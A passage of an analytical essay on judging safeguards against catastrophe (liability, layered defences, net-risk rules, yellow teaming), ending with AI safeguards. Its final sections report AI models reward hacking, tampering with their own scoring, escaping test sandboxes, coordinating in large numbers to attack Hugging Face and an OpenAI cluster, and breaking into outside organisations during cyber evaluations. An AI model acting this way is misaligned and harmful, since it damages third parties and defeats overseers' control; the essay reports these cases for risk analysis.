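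The objection Buterin found most convincing came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that these defences might take decades, while dangerously capable AI could be only a few years away, so somebody must also slow AI development. Buterin now accepts that this may be necessary, and discusses legal liability and, as a stronger measure, a temporary limit on computing power. He regards both as ways to gain time. He accepts that limits on nuclear weapons have worked so far, but doubts that such restraint can work forever because, unless some authority controls everyone, whoever cheats most successfully gets ahead.

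Funding is another obstacle. Clean air in a public building protects everyone who enters, whether or not they paid for it, so companies have little reason to supply it. Buterin admits that many of the technologies he favours need public or charitable funding, and that such funding often goes to insiders or to whatever is popular.

### Telling defence from attack

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is never possible "to separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen, who quotes him, mentions Australian researchers who modified a mousepox virus while looking for a way to control mice. They unexpectedly created a strain so deadly that it killed even some vaccinated animals, and other scientists worried that the same change might work in smallpox.

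Computer security has the same problem. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of software that automatically tests a network for weaknesses. The owner can use the results to repair the network, and an intruder can use them to break in. According to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whether an AI system favours attack or defence depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, and the same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on AI for defence may also speed up attacks, sometimes in ways that are hard to predict.

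One response is to control who gets a tool first. If defenders can use the testing software some months before anyone else, they can fix the flaws it finds. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends this kind of differential access, and advises developers to assess a system's offensive and defensive uses. Early access helps a bank with a large security team more than a small hospital that cannot make the fixes in time. Whoever decides who counts as a defender also gains some of the central power that Buterin hoped to avoid.

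Von Neumann exaggerated, because some technologies, such as air filters, are much harder to misuse than others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have a large advantage in biology, since an engineered germ can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. That is a strong argument against relying on cures, but filters and good masks work on any airborne germ, even one that nobody has identified.

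*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that defence would have to be good enough in every important field. Filters, for example, do not protect a power grid from a cyberattack. Defensive technology can therefore remove some dangers, but it is unlikely to be enough by itself.

### Making people pay for harm

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm without anyone telling them how. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage, which is an expected $10 million a year. If a safer process would prevent the accident for $4 million a year, a company that must pay for all the damage will choose the safer process.

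But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If this one is worth $1 billion, the accident would bankrupt it, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year, and it saves money by keeping the dangerous process. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters. After Bhopal, Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million, less than $1,000 for each of the more than half a million officially recognised victims.

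Compulsory insurance can close part of this gap, because an insurer that has to pay for the damage will want to check the risk. In the 1860s, when boilers often exploded, the Hartford Steam Boiler company began inspecting the boilers it insured. Cotton‐Barratt and colleagues suggest insurance to make those who create catastrophic risks face the expected cost. However, insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for an engineered pandemic. For nuclear power, American law limits what the industry must pay for an accident, so the public carries the risk of damage above that limit.

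Cotton‐Barratt and colleagues want the law to punish people who create or hide catastrophic risks, but they warn that the threat of blame often leads people to conceal a danger, which can make it worse. Since the 1970s, American pilots have usually been able to avoid a penalty by promptly reporting their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and airlines learn about problems before they cause a crash. This works less well when a mistake has already killed thousands of people, because nobody can reasonably offer immunity for that.

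It also matters who is liable. Buterin would start with the users of an AI system because they decide what it does. He worries that developers who are liable for everything their customers do will keep their software secret and watch the customers closely. But some users are poor or anonymous, so he accepts that developers and companies that offer AI as a service should share liability. He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable, which would encourage everyone to secure their computers. None of these rules would cover armed forces, which governments usually exempt from their own safety laws.

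Badly designed payments can increase the harm they are supposed to reduce. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories that made the refrigerant HCFC-22 could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a by-product and very strong greenhouse gas. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories appear to have produced more HFC-23 to earn credits for destroying it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

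Strict rules in one country may also drive a dangerous industry to another. A treaty can prevent this if staying out is costly. The Montreal Protocol made it costly by restricting trade with countries that didn't join, but governments rarely agree to restrict trade with their most important partners.

### The case for acting downstream

Upstream measures usually need years of negotiation or research, and often the cooperation of people who profit from the danger. Downstream measures can start sooner and with less cooperation. Experts said after Bhopal that a wet cloth over the face would have protected many people, but nobody had told the residents. Teaching them this would have required no research or treaty. In 1986 the United States passed a law that made companies tell local emergency planners which dangerous chemicals they stored. The law also had an upstream effect, because having to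 publish their stocks gave companies a reason to reduce them.

Downstream measures also work when nobody has identified the cause. Cotton‐Barratt and colleagues sort man-made risks by how many people it takes to cause them and whether those people foresee or intend the harm. Each kind needs different prevention. Safer procedures can prevent a laboratory accident, but they can't prevent a war or the harm from a product that nobody yet suspects is dangerous. Stored food helps people survive a lost harvest whether a volcano, an asteroid or the smoke of a nuclear war blocked the sunlight.

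They argue that humanity should invest substantially in all three of its layers of defence against extinction: prevention, response and resilience. If the layers fail independently, the chance that a danger gets through all of them is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the chances that each layer fails. If each fails 10 percent of the time, *P* is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. Halving any one of the three halves *P*, regardless of how reliable that layer already is. It therefore makes sense to spend money wherever halving the failure rate is cheapest, and that is often a layer that people have neglected.

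This calculation concerns only extinction. If resilience stops a catastrophe at the last moment, billions of people could still die, whereas successful prevention saves them all. Anyone who also cares about disasters that humanity would survive should therefore give prevention more weight than the calculation does.

### When the layers fail together

As with the three spacecraft computers, the 0.1 percent figure holds only if no single event can weaken every layer. A war between great powers could make governments careless with dangerous weapons, stop them from cooperating against a pandemic, and destroy the food stores survivors would need. In each row of the table below, every layer fails 10 percent of the time on average. The second and third rows assume an occasional shared crisis in which each layer has a 90 percent chance of failing.

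| Relation between the layers | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% |
| Shared crisis 1% of the time | 0.8% |
| Shared crisis 5% of the time | 3.7% |
| Always fail together | 10% |

A crisis that is present only 5 percent of the time makes the total risk 37 times larger. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this, because each would still work nine times out of ten. Bhopal is a small-scale example. The plant was losing money, and its managers were cutting spending on staff and maintenance, which weakened several protections at once.

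Cotton‐Barratt and colleagues call conditions that weaken the layers, such as bad global governance, "risk factors". In the third row of the table, halving the frequency of the shared crisis would roughly halve the total risk, about as much as doubling the reliability of one layer. This is a good argument for some upstream work, such as keeping peace between great powers, even for people who doubt that all dangers share a root cause.

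### Anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further in defence of downstream measures. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them. He thought modern governments relied far too much on anticipation.

His main reason was that people are bad at predicting which dangers will be real. Money spent on a danger that never appears is wasted, but general resources such as wealth, knowledge and good hospitals can help with almost anything. Suppose a country faces 200 equally serious dangers and can afford to prevent only 20. Preventing those 20 removes a tenth of the expected harm. If the same money could instead reduce the damage from every danger by a quarter, it would do much more good, and the country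 would not need a list of the dangers.

Like Deutsch, Wildavsky thought that holding back new technology can make people less safe, partly because they never learn from its failures. Richer societies are generally healthier, so he counted the economic growth lost to regulation as a loss of safety. The link between wealth and health is well established across countries, but it does not show that any particular rule causes more deaths than it prevents. Removing lead from petrol, for instance, greatly benefited both health and the economy.

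He still recommended anticipation when people can predict a danger with confidence and know what to do about it. He recommended resilience when they are uncertain about both, as they are with many side effects of a new technology. MIC at Bhopal called for anticipation, since chemists knew it was deadly and the plant could have managed without storing it.

His rule, like Deutsch's argument, is least helpful for irreversible dangers. For those, a small chance of disaster can justify prevention even when the prediction is poor, as long as it does not create a comparable danger.

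## How to judge a proposed safeguard

A safeguard against one catastrophe can create a comparable one, so anyone judging it has to weigh the two against each other. Wiener proposed a rule for doing this in 1998. The Consilience Project offers two procedures, one for deciding whether a problem needs an invention and another for finding an invention's side effects. The rule can't account for side effects nobody has thought of, and the procedures don't separate large side effects from small ones, so it makes sense to use them together.

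### The net-risk rule

Wiener's rule is to choose the option with the highest value of

ΔTR − ΔCR

where ΔTR is the reduction in the target risk and ΔCR is the increase in countervailing risks. He compares it with three simpler rules. "First, do no harm", taken literally, forbids any countervailing risk. The political scientist Charles Lindblom went to the other extreme in 1959, when he advised officials to "muddle through" and leave many side effects to other agencies. The third rule requires only that a safeguard do more good than harm.

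The rules can lead to different choices. The figures below are invented.

| Option | Deaths prevented per year | Deaths caused per year | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| C | 110 | 55 | 55 |

Somebody who refuses to do any harm must choose A, and somebody who ignores side effects chooses C. All three options do more good than harm, so the third rule does not narrow the choice, but Wiener's rule selects B.

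He also subtracts what the safeguard costs. A measure that prevents $100 million of harm for $80 million yields a gain of $20 million, but a side effect that does $30 million of harm turns that gain into a loss of $10 million. Even a countervailing risk much smaller than the target risk can therefore make a safeguard not worth adopting. Cost and countervailing risk are separate, since a vaccine can save money and still make a few people ill.

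Deaths are not always interchangeable. In research that Wiener cites, people preferred dying of a sudden injury to dying of cancer by a factor of about two. He accepts that such preferences matter and that some comparisons are difficult, but he points out that officials who refuse to compare risks still choose between them, only arbitrarily. Analysts often assume the worst about the target risk but demand hard proof of a countervailing one, and Wiener wants both held to the same standard of evidence.

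The rule also has to account for the resources that analysis uses and the harm that the target risk does during the delay. But officials cannot tell how valuable a study of a side effect would be until they know how serious the side effect is, which is what they need the study for. They also cannot just stop after the first few effects, because later ones may be larger. Wiener saw no exact solution, but he suggested that agencies work in stages, starting with a quick estimate, and later check how well their quick estimates matched the full studies.

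American law has adopted parts of this approach. President Clinton's 1993 order on regulation, which Wiener helped draft, required agencies to count the damage their rules might do to health, safety and the environment. Since 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency has been free to relax a limit on a contaminant in drinking water if the strictest limit would increase other health risks.

### Airbags and the frontier

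Wiener and the policy analyst John Graham pictured these choices as a curve, the "risk protection frontier". Each point on it shows the most protection against the target risk that people can achieve, with the technology and money they have, for a given level of protection against the countervailing risk. Anyone on the curve can get more of one kind of protection only by giving up some of the other.

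Passenger-side airbags, which had saved 164 people and killed 32 children by 1997, passed the test of doing more good than harm, with a net gain of 132 lives. But something better might have been available. Wiener described two ways to change them:

- **Move along the frontier.** Car makers could make airbags inflate less forcefully, or owners could disconnect them. Fewer children would die, but the airbags would save fewer adults.
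- **Shift the frontier outward.** Engineers could develop a "smart" airbag that killed fewer children and also saved more adults. Wiener calls such an improvement "risk-superior".

Car makers began fitting less forceful airbags in 1998 models. A 2006 study led by Carin Olson found that both the older and newer designs reduced the risk of death for people in front seats by about a tenth. The older ones raised the risk for children under six by about two-thirds, while the newer ones showed no clear increase. Adults apparently lost little or no protection, so the original airbags could probably have been made safer for children without making adults less safe. An apparent tradeoff may only reflect a poor design, which is worth checking before accepting it. Parents could also protect children without any new technology by putting them in the back seat.

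The net figure of 132 does not distinguish the adults whom airbags saved from the children they killed. The adults were often not wearing seat belts, and they could choose their cars and vote. Wiener thought governments might owe special concern to victims like the children, who could do neither. His rule allows officials to give some deaths extra weight, but they should say so and say how much.

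Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes a successful outward shift. Meat companies add nitrites to bacon to prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, but nitrites can turn into chemicals that cause cancer. Banning nitrites would have exchanged one risk for the other. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead told companies to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar substance, which blocks that reaction. Within a year of the start of inspections, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the cancer-causing chemicals, and bacon was still safe from botulism.

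An outward shift usually creates a new tradeoff. In the 1860s the surgeon Joseph Lister began using antiseptics, and deaths from infection after amputations at one hospital fell from 45 to 15 percent. But the antiseptics damaged patients' tissue. Lister spent two decades looking for gentler ones, and surgeons later learned to sterilise their instruments with heat.

### A hypothetical catastrophe

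The same rule applies to catastrophes, with probabilities in place of death counts. In this hypothetical case, there is a 0.1 percent chance every year of a catastrophe from which civilisation never recovers. A safeguard would halve that chance for 50 years. The total risk over the period is

without the safeguard: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

with the safeguard: 1 − 0.9995⁵⁰ ≈ 2.5%

The safeguard removes about 2.4 percentage points of risk. Introducing it may also carry a one-time chance of an equally bad and irreversible outcome, such as a permanent tyranny. If that chance is above about 2.4 percent, or roughly 1 in 40, the safeguard is not worth having. Many people would dismiss a 1 in 40 chance as "unlikely".

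The limit depends on how long the safeguard works and how bad the new outcome would be. The table gives the highest one-time chance that people should accept in each case.

| Safeguard works for | New outcome a tenth as bad | Equally bad | Ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 50 years | 24% | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| 100 years | 46% | 4.6% | 0.46% |

A safeguard that works for only ten years must be very unlikely to do permanent damage. If people can recover from its worst side effect, they can accept a substantial chance of it. The last column might apply if most people would survive the original disaster but the safeguard could cause human extinction.

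A safeguard may also add a small risk for every year it operates. The limit for an equally bad outcome is then 0.05 percent a year, however long the safeguard runs. People can stop using it if they learn that the danger is greater than they thought. They cannot do this with a one-time risk, which is a reason to prefer reversible safeguards.

Errors in the estimates matter a great deal. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is really 0.01 percent, the limit in the original case falls from 2.4 percent to about 0.25 percent. If experts think the one-time chance of the side effect is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent, the average is about 5 percent, well over the 2.4 percent limit. Choosing a figure in between, such as 1 percent, would lead to approving the safeguard by mistake.

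Nobody can measure most of these numbers, but the calculation still helps people who disagree about a safeguard see which number they disagree about and how far it would have to change to reverse the decision.

### Prudent problem-solving

The Consilience Project starts earlier, before anyone has a safeguard to evaluate. Its argument for looking at causes first leads to a procedure with five steps:

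1. Identify the problem and the needs or values that a solution should serve.
2. Ask whether it is really a problem that needs fixing, or a part of life that people would do better to accept. The writers give the examples of grief and the effort of walking instead of driving.
3. Look for the causes and try to remove them, especially if people created them.
4. If a problem remains, look for places where it does not occur and find out why. Failing that, find a new use for an existing technology whose risks people already understand.
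5. Invent something new only if none of this works, and examine the invention's side effects before using it.

The steps would have helped with leaded petrol. General Motors' engineers already knew that alcohol prevented engine knock, so they could have stopped at the fourth step.

The procedure would have been less useful for the refrigerators of the 1920s, which used poisonous refrigerants. The underlying cause was people's wish to keep food cold, which nobody could remove. An engineer who followed the steps might well have reached the fifth step and invented CFCs.

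The second step, deciding whether something is a problem at all, is the weakest. It could save people from some unnecessary products, but it can also become an excuse for leaving others to suffer. A healthy person may be quicker than someone in pain to see pain as an essential part of life, so people who have the problem should have a large say in whether it counts as one.

Existing technologies can also be dangerous in a new setting. Thalidomide was already on sale as a sedative before doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. The drug was fairly new and nobody had properly tested it in pregnancy, so it would not have met the project's condition that the risks be well understood. But its makers were confident it was safe, and a hurried team could make the same mistake.

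Following the steps in order is also a problem in an emergency, because people need vaccines long before anyone can remove the causes of pandemics. The procedure is more reasonable as a list of options to consider than as a series of steps that must each be completed before the next.

### Yellow teaming

For inventions that reach the fifth step, The Consilience Project recommends yellow teaming, a variation on red teaming. A red team acts as an attacker and tries to make a product or plan fail, while a yellow team assumes it works and looks for the harm it will cause elsewhere.

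Airbags have killed people both by malfunctioning and by working as designed. The Japanese manufacturer Takata used a propellant that broke down in heat and humidity, so some of its airbags exploded and threw metal into the car, killing more than 25 people in the United States. Red teams look for this kind of failure. Most of the airbags that killed children in the 1990s inflated as their designers intended, which is the kind of danger a yellow team looks for.

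The project's sample questions include these, in shortened form:

- What do people have to take from nature to make the product?
- Does it contain substances that are known to affect living things?
- Does it affect the oceans, the atmosphere or anything else that countries share?
- What will users do more of, and what will they do less of?
- Who will gain power from it?
- Does it benefit people today at the expense of people in the future?
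- How will competitors respond, and could their response start an arms race?

The team should also expect people to use the product in every way its design allows. Twitter's designers made it for short public messages, but it also suited propagandists using automated accounts. If the answers point to an arms race, the team may need to change people's incentives before releasing the product.

Yellow teaming has had some use in industry. Arm, a British chip designer, teaches it to software developers and suggests using an AI assistant to work through the questions. Arm credits the idea partly to the Consilience Project's essay. An Arm employee also presented Tethics & Chill's *Yellow-Teaming 101*, an online session whose event page lists 37 attendees. Arm says the method leads to better products, but its description of the method includes no comparison with products whose developers did not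 use it.

Such a comparison would be valuable because the method has two limits. The questions have no set end, so a team could spend years following one effect to the next. They also produce a list without weights, like the project's list of 33 side effects of fertiliser, in which a minor harm takes up as much space as a major one. Wiener's rule can help with both problems because it gives a reason to stop investigating and a way to add up the results.

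Developers who examine their own product also have a reason to find nothing serious. An outside team would be more credible, particularly if its pay did not depend on the launch. Even an honest team can miss what nobody can measure yet, such as the build-up of CFCs in the air in the 1930s.

### How often fixes backfire

Medicine comes closest to having a measured rate. The Harvard study of New York hospitals implied that treatment killed more than 150,000 patients a year across the United States, about three times as many as road accidents did. Many of the victims were old and already very ill, so the years of life lost were fewer than that comparison suggests. Hospitals can do this much harm and still save far more people than they kill.

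No similar survey exists for safeguards in general, so Wiener's view that regulation had helped overall rested on judgement. He called for regular statistics on the risks that rules reduce and the risks they increase, so that researchers could link the results to particular policies.

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) tested a related claim that cautious governments often regulate dangers that do not exist. The researchers searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups, and collected 88 alleged cases of needless regulation. They counted a case as needless only if a government had acted and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more), that the suspected danger was not real.

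Only four cases passed:

- the American campaign to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- American reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs in food
- a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned

The danger was real in about a third of the 88 cases, and the science was still unsettled in another third. In most of the rest, governments had never acted, critics had looked at only part of the risk, or the safeguard had replaced one risk with another.

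Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called testing the claim an excellent idea, but objected that the researchers had used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. Their definition of a false alarm is also strict, because it excludes any danger that is still unsettled. If half of the unsettled cases eventually proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 19, which would still be a minority even though critics of regulation had supplied most of the examples.

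The study did not measure how often safeguards backfire. It put tradeoffs between risks in a separate category, so the four would not include a rule that addressed a real danger but created a worse one. It also started with cases that people had complained about, so the result is not a rate for regulation as a whole.

The swine flu campaign was needless and harmful. After the virus infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one of them, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse or kill, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

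The decision was more reasonable than the outcome suggests. According to Hansen and Tickner, the 1957 flu pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion. A vaccination campaign that prevented half of such losses would pay for itself if the chance of a pandemic was above 4 percent, and officials believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. But they gave too little attention to one adviser's better suggestion, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the virus spread. Others thought that distribution would then take too long. This was a fair concern, since in 1957 people had received only about a quarter of the doses before the large outbreaks began. Still, storing the vaccine would have avoided nearly all the harm that vaccination caused.

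### Benefits that critics leave out

A count of harmful side effects is misleading if nobody counts the good ones. The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz made this objection in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002). They argued that academics, courts and White House officials had looked hard for countervailing risks while neglecting co-benefits, although there was no general reason to expect the harmful effects to be larger. An analysis that includes only the harmful ones will be biased against regulation. The net-risk rule therefore needs another term:

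ΔTR + co-benefits − ΔCR − costs

Catalytic converters, for example, had a co-benefit that had little to do with smog. They removed so much carbon monoxide from exhaust that fewer people died from accidentally breathing it, for instance in closed garages. Joshua Mott and his colleagues estimated in 2002 that about 11,700 more Americans would have died this way by 1998 if the death rate had stayed at its pre-1975 level.

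Co-benefits can be larger than the intended benefit. In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency limited mercury emissions from power stations at an estimated cost of $9.6 billion a year. It put the measurable benefit of less mercury at $4 to $6 million, but the same equipment would also remove fine particles that damage the lungs, and the agency valued the benefits of that at $37 to $90 billion. Critics replied that a rule aimed directly at the particles might have been cheaper. That is a good reason to compare the two rules, but cleaner air benefits people whichever pollutant the rule targets.

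### Backfire as a stock argument

The economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of arguments against reform in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found that opponents of the French Revolution, of votes for all and of the welfare state kept making the same three claims. "Perversity" is the claim that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, as when critics of poor relief in England said it created more poverty. "Futility" is the claim that a reform will change nothing, and "jeopardy" is the claim that it will endanger something valuable people already have.

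Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire. But he thought perverse effects were less common than the popularity of the argument suggested, and that they often cancel only part of the benefit, as seems to have happened with seat belts. He also found that reformers had stock arguments of their own, such as the claim that disaster is certain unless people act at once. Supporters of a safeguard against catastrophe can fall into the habit of making this claim as easily as opponents can fall into predicting that the safeguard will backfire.

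Opponents of a safeguard can also obstruct it by demanding burdensome analysis. Esty reported that American environmentalists distrusted risk analysis because they saw some versions as covert deregulation. One Republican proposal in the 1990s would have required a study covering 23 criteria for every rule that affected more than 100 people or cost more than $1 million. Esty agreed that the proposal was meant to obstruct the agency, but thought environmentalists were wrong to reject risk analysis altogether, because special interests can distort decisions more easily when nobody has set out the reasons for them.

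### Why the past is a poor guide to catastrophe

Even a perfect record of past safeguards would reveal little about unprecedented ones. In the hypothetical case above, the safeguard was worth having only if its chance of causing a catastrophe was below 2.4 percent. To be 95 percent confident of that, people would need to have seen about 125 comparable safeguards, none of which caused a catastrophe. For a limit of 0.24 percent, they would need about 1,250. Nobody has a record like that, since past safeguards such as seat belts are hardly comparable with a programme to cool the planet.

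Averages can also hide rare disasters. If 99 safeguards each save 1,000 lives and the hundredth kills a million people, 99 percent succeeded, but together they did far more harm than good. The record cannot show that a new safeguard is dangerous either, so people have to study how that safeguard works, try it on a small scale where they can, and keep the ability to stop it.

Uncertainty of this kind can make any action look too risky. Many people consider it worse to cause a disaster than to let one happen, and they compare every proposal with doing nothing. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 equally likely futures end in catastrophe if nobody acts. A safeguard that prevents 40 of those catastrophes but causes catastrophes in 20 other futures lowers the risk from 5 to 3 percent. Yet somebody who considers causing a catastrophe three times as bad as failing to prevent one will reject the safeguard,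 because the 20 it causes count as 60, which is more than the 40 it prevents.

If the safeguard already existed, the same person would also refuse to remove it, since removal would prevent 20 catastrophes and cause 40. They would keep whatever they had, whether the risk was 3 percent or 5. In 2006 Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a similar check, the reversal test. People who think a change in either direction would be bad should be able to explain why the present situation happens to be the best one.

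The harm from a safeguard may deserve different treatment if it falls on people who never agreed to it or if the evidence about it is poorer. But doing nothing also harms people. Food irradiation could have prevented some food poisoning, but regulators held it back because they feared a danger that turned out not to exist.

### Questions to ask about a safeguard

These questions cover the main ways earlier safeguards did harm. They apply to upstream measures, downstream measures, and the option of doing nothing.

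1. Can anyone remove the cause instead, and what would people lose if they did?
2. What will people use in place of whatever the safeguard removes, and where will it end up?
3. What will people do differently once they feel safer, and how will rivals respond?
4. Could someone use the safeguard, or the knowledge behind it, as a weapon?
5. Can its failure start an accident, and could a single event disable it along with its backups?
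6. What happens if it stops suddenly, and is the underlying danger growing in the meantime?
7. Who gains power from it, and who could take that power away?
8. Who bears the new risks, and did they have a say?
9. Which other risks would it reduce?
10. If it turns out to be a mistake, how soon would anyone notice, and could they still undo it?

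## Judging safeguards for advanced AI

The most capable AI systems can now write software and break into computers with little human help. A few companies, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete to build them, and so do the United States and China. The table lists five of the main safeguards in use or proposed, the risk each one targets, and the most serious risk it could create.

| Safeguard | Target risk | Main countervailing risk |
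|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | A system acts against the intentions of its developers or users | AI becomes easier to sell, and more useful to a malicious owner |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | A company releases a system without knowing what it can do | The test itself does damage |
| Licensing and chip controls | Reckless or malicious developers build powerful systems | A few companies and governments gain too much power, and rivals make their own chips |
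| Open release of model weights | A few companies control AI | Anybody can misuse the model, and nobody can recall it |
| Pausing or slowing | Developers move faster than they can make systems safe | Less careful developers take the lead, and people wait longer for the benefits |

### Alignment training

Companies use alignment training to make an AI system behave as they intend. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback:

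1. The system produces several answers to the same request.
2. People choose the answers they prefer.
3. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices.
4. They adjust the first system until its answers get high scores from the second model.

The method began partly as safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. A person taught the robot by choosing between pairs of short video clips about 900 times. The researchers hoped people could one day use the method to teach a system goals that nobody can write as a formula.

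Feedback training also made chatbots much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, launched that November, and Microsoft and Google hurried to release their own chatbots.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) between 2017 and 2020. He argued that the method still mattered little commercially, because training a system to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that by the time it mattered more, somebody else would almost certainly have developed it. He also argued that safety researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study harder problems, such as how people can judge answers they do not understand. He did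 not claim that all RLHF research makes AI safer.

One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* replied that ChatGPT owed most of its success to feedback training, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by starting an arms race. Another commenter agreed with Christiano, arguing that the team behind ChatGPT would have found this method or an equally good one without him. ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model than GPT-3 and a free website open to anyone, so feedback training was not solely responsible for its success or for any harm that followed.

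The dispute is mostly about how much sooner the method will bring advanced AI. Suppose the chance of AI causing a catastrophe falls by half a percentage point each year as researchers learn more about safety. A method that lowers the chance by 2 points is worth having unless it brings advanced AI forward by more than four years. Both numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for cases where safety research also makes AI more capable. For example, a system that learns to be truthful may also learn more about the world, which would make it better at research of every kind. They advise researchers to measure how their work affects both safety and general ability, and to favour work that improves safety relative to general ability. A strict version of this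 advice would exclude some of the most widely used safeguards, such as feedback training, which companies adopted quickly because it improved their products. A safeguard that only costs companies money may need to be required by law.

Even perfect alignment training would not remove the danger of misuse. Nielsen points out that a completely obedient system far more intelligent than people could do enormous damage for a dictator or a cult like Aum Shinrikyo. He thinks the basic problem is how much power the system gives its owner or itself. This is a good reason to guard against misuse as well, though it does little to justify giving up alignment training, because a disobedient system of the same power would be dangerous whoever owned it.

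Badly designed training can also teach a system to misbehave. If a system can earn a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, training rewards the cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models and the original model, before this training, did not go as far in the same simulations.

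Anthropic was testing its own products, so the comparison needs independent confirmation, but it supports fixing the training tasks as an upstream measure. In April 2026 the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while staff checked them. The staff found problems in more than a tenth of the tasks.

### Tests that caused real attacks

Before releasing an AI system, companies measure how well it can attack computers. They give it a practice target inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and switch off some of its usual safeguards to see its full ability. In 2026 several of these tests led to attacks on real organisations.

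The largest attack came from an OpenAI test in July. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

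The agents took control of servers at Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. METR found that many of the agents had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had produced them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack did not improve their scores.

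OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. One of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related incident in early July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

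OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model broke into the real systems of outside organisations, three in total. In one case, a model published a harmful program that ran on 15 real systems before the website hosting it took it down. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

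The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest carried on, another concluded despite them that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warned that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach before publishing had not noticed the attacks.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but companies run these tests thousands of times. At that rate, 10,000 independent runs would have about a 35 percent chance of causing at least one break-in. In practice, the runs were not independent. Four of the six hit the same organisation through the same faulty test, so fixing one fault can remove much of the risk.

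OpenAI and Anthropic both changed how they test. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Anthropic asks outside testers to check before each test that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what it may and may not attack, and watch the test as it runs. These measures are all downstream except checking that the task can be solved, which removes one of the causes.

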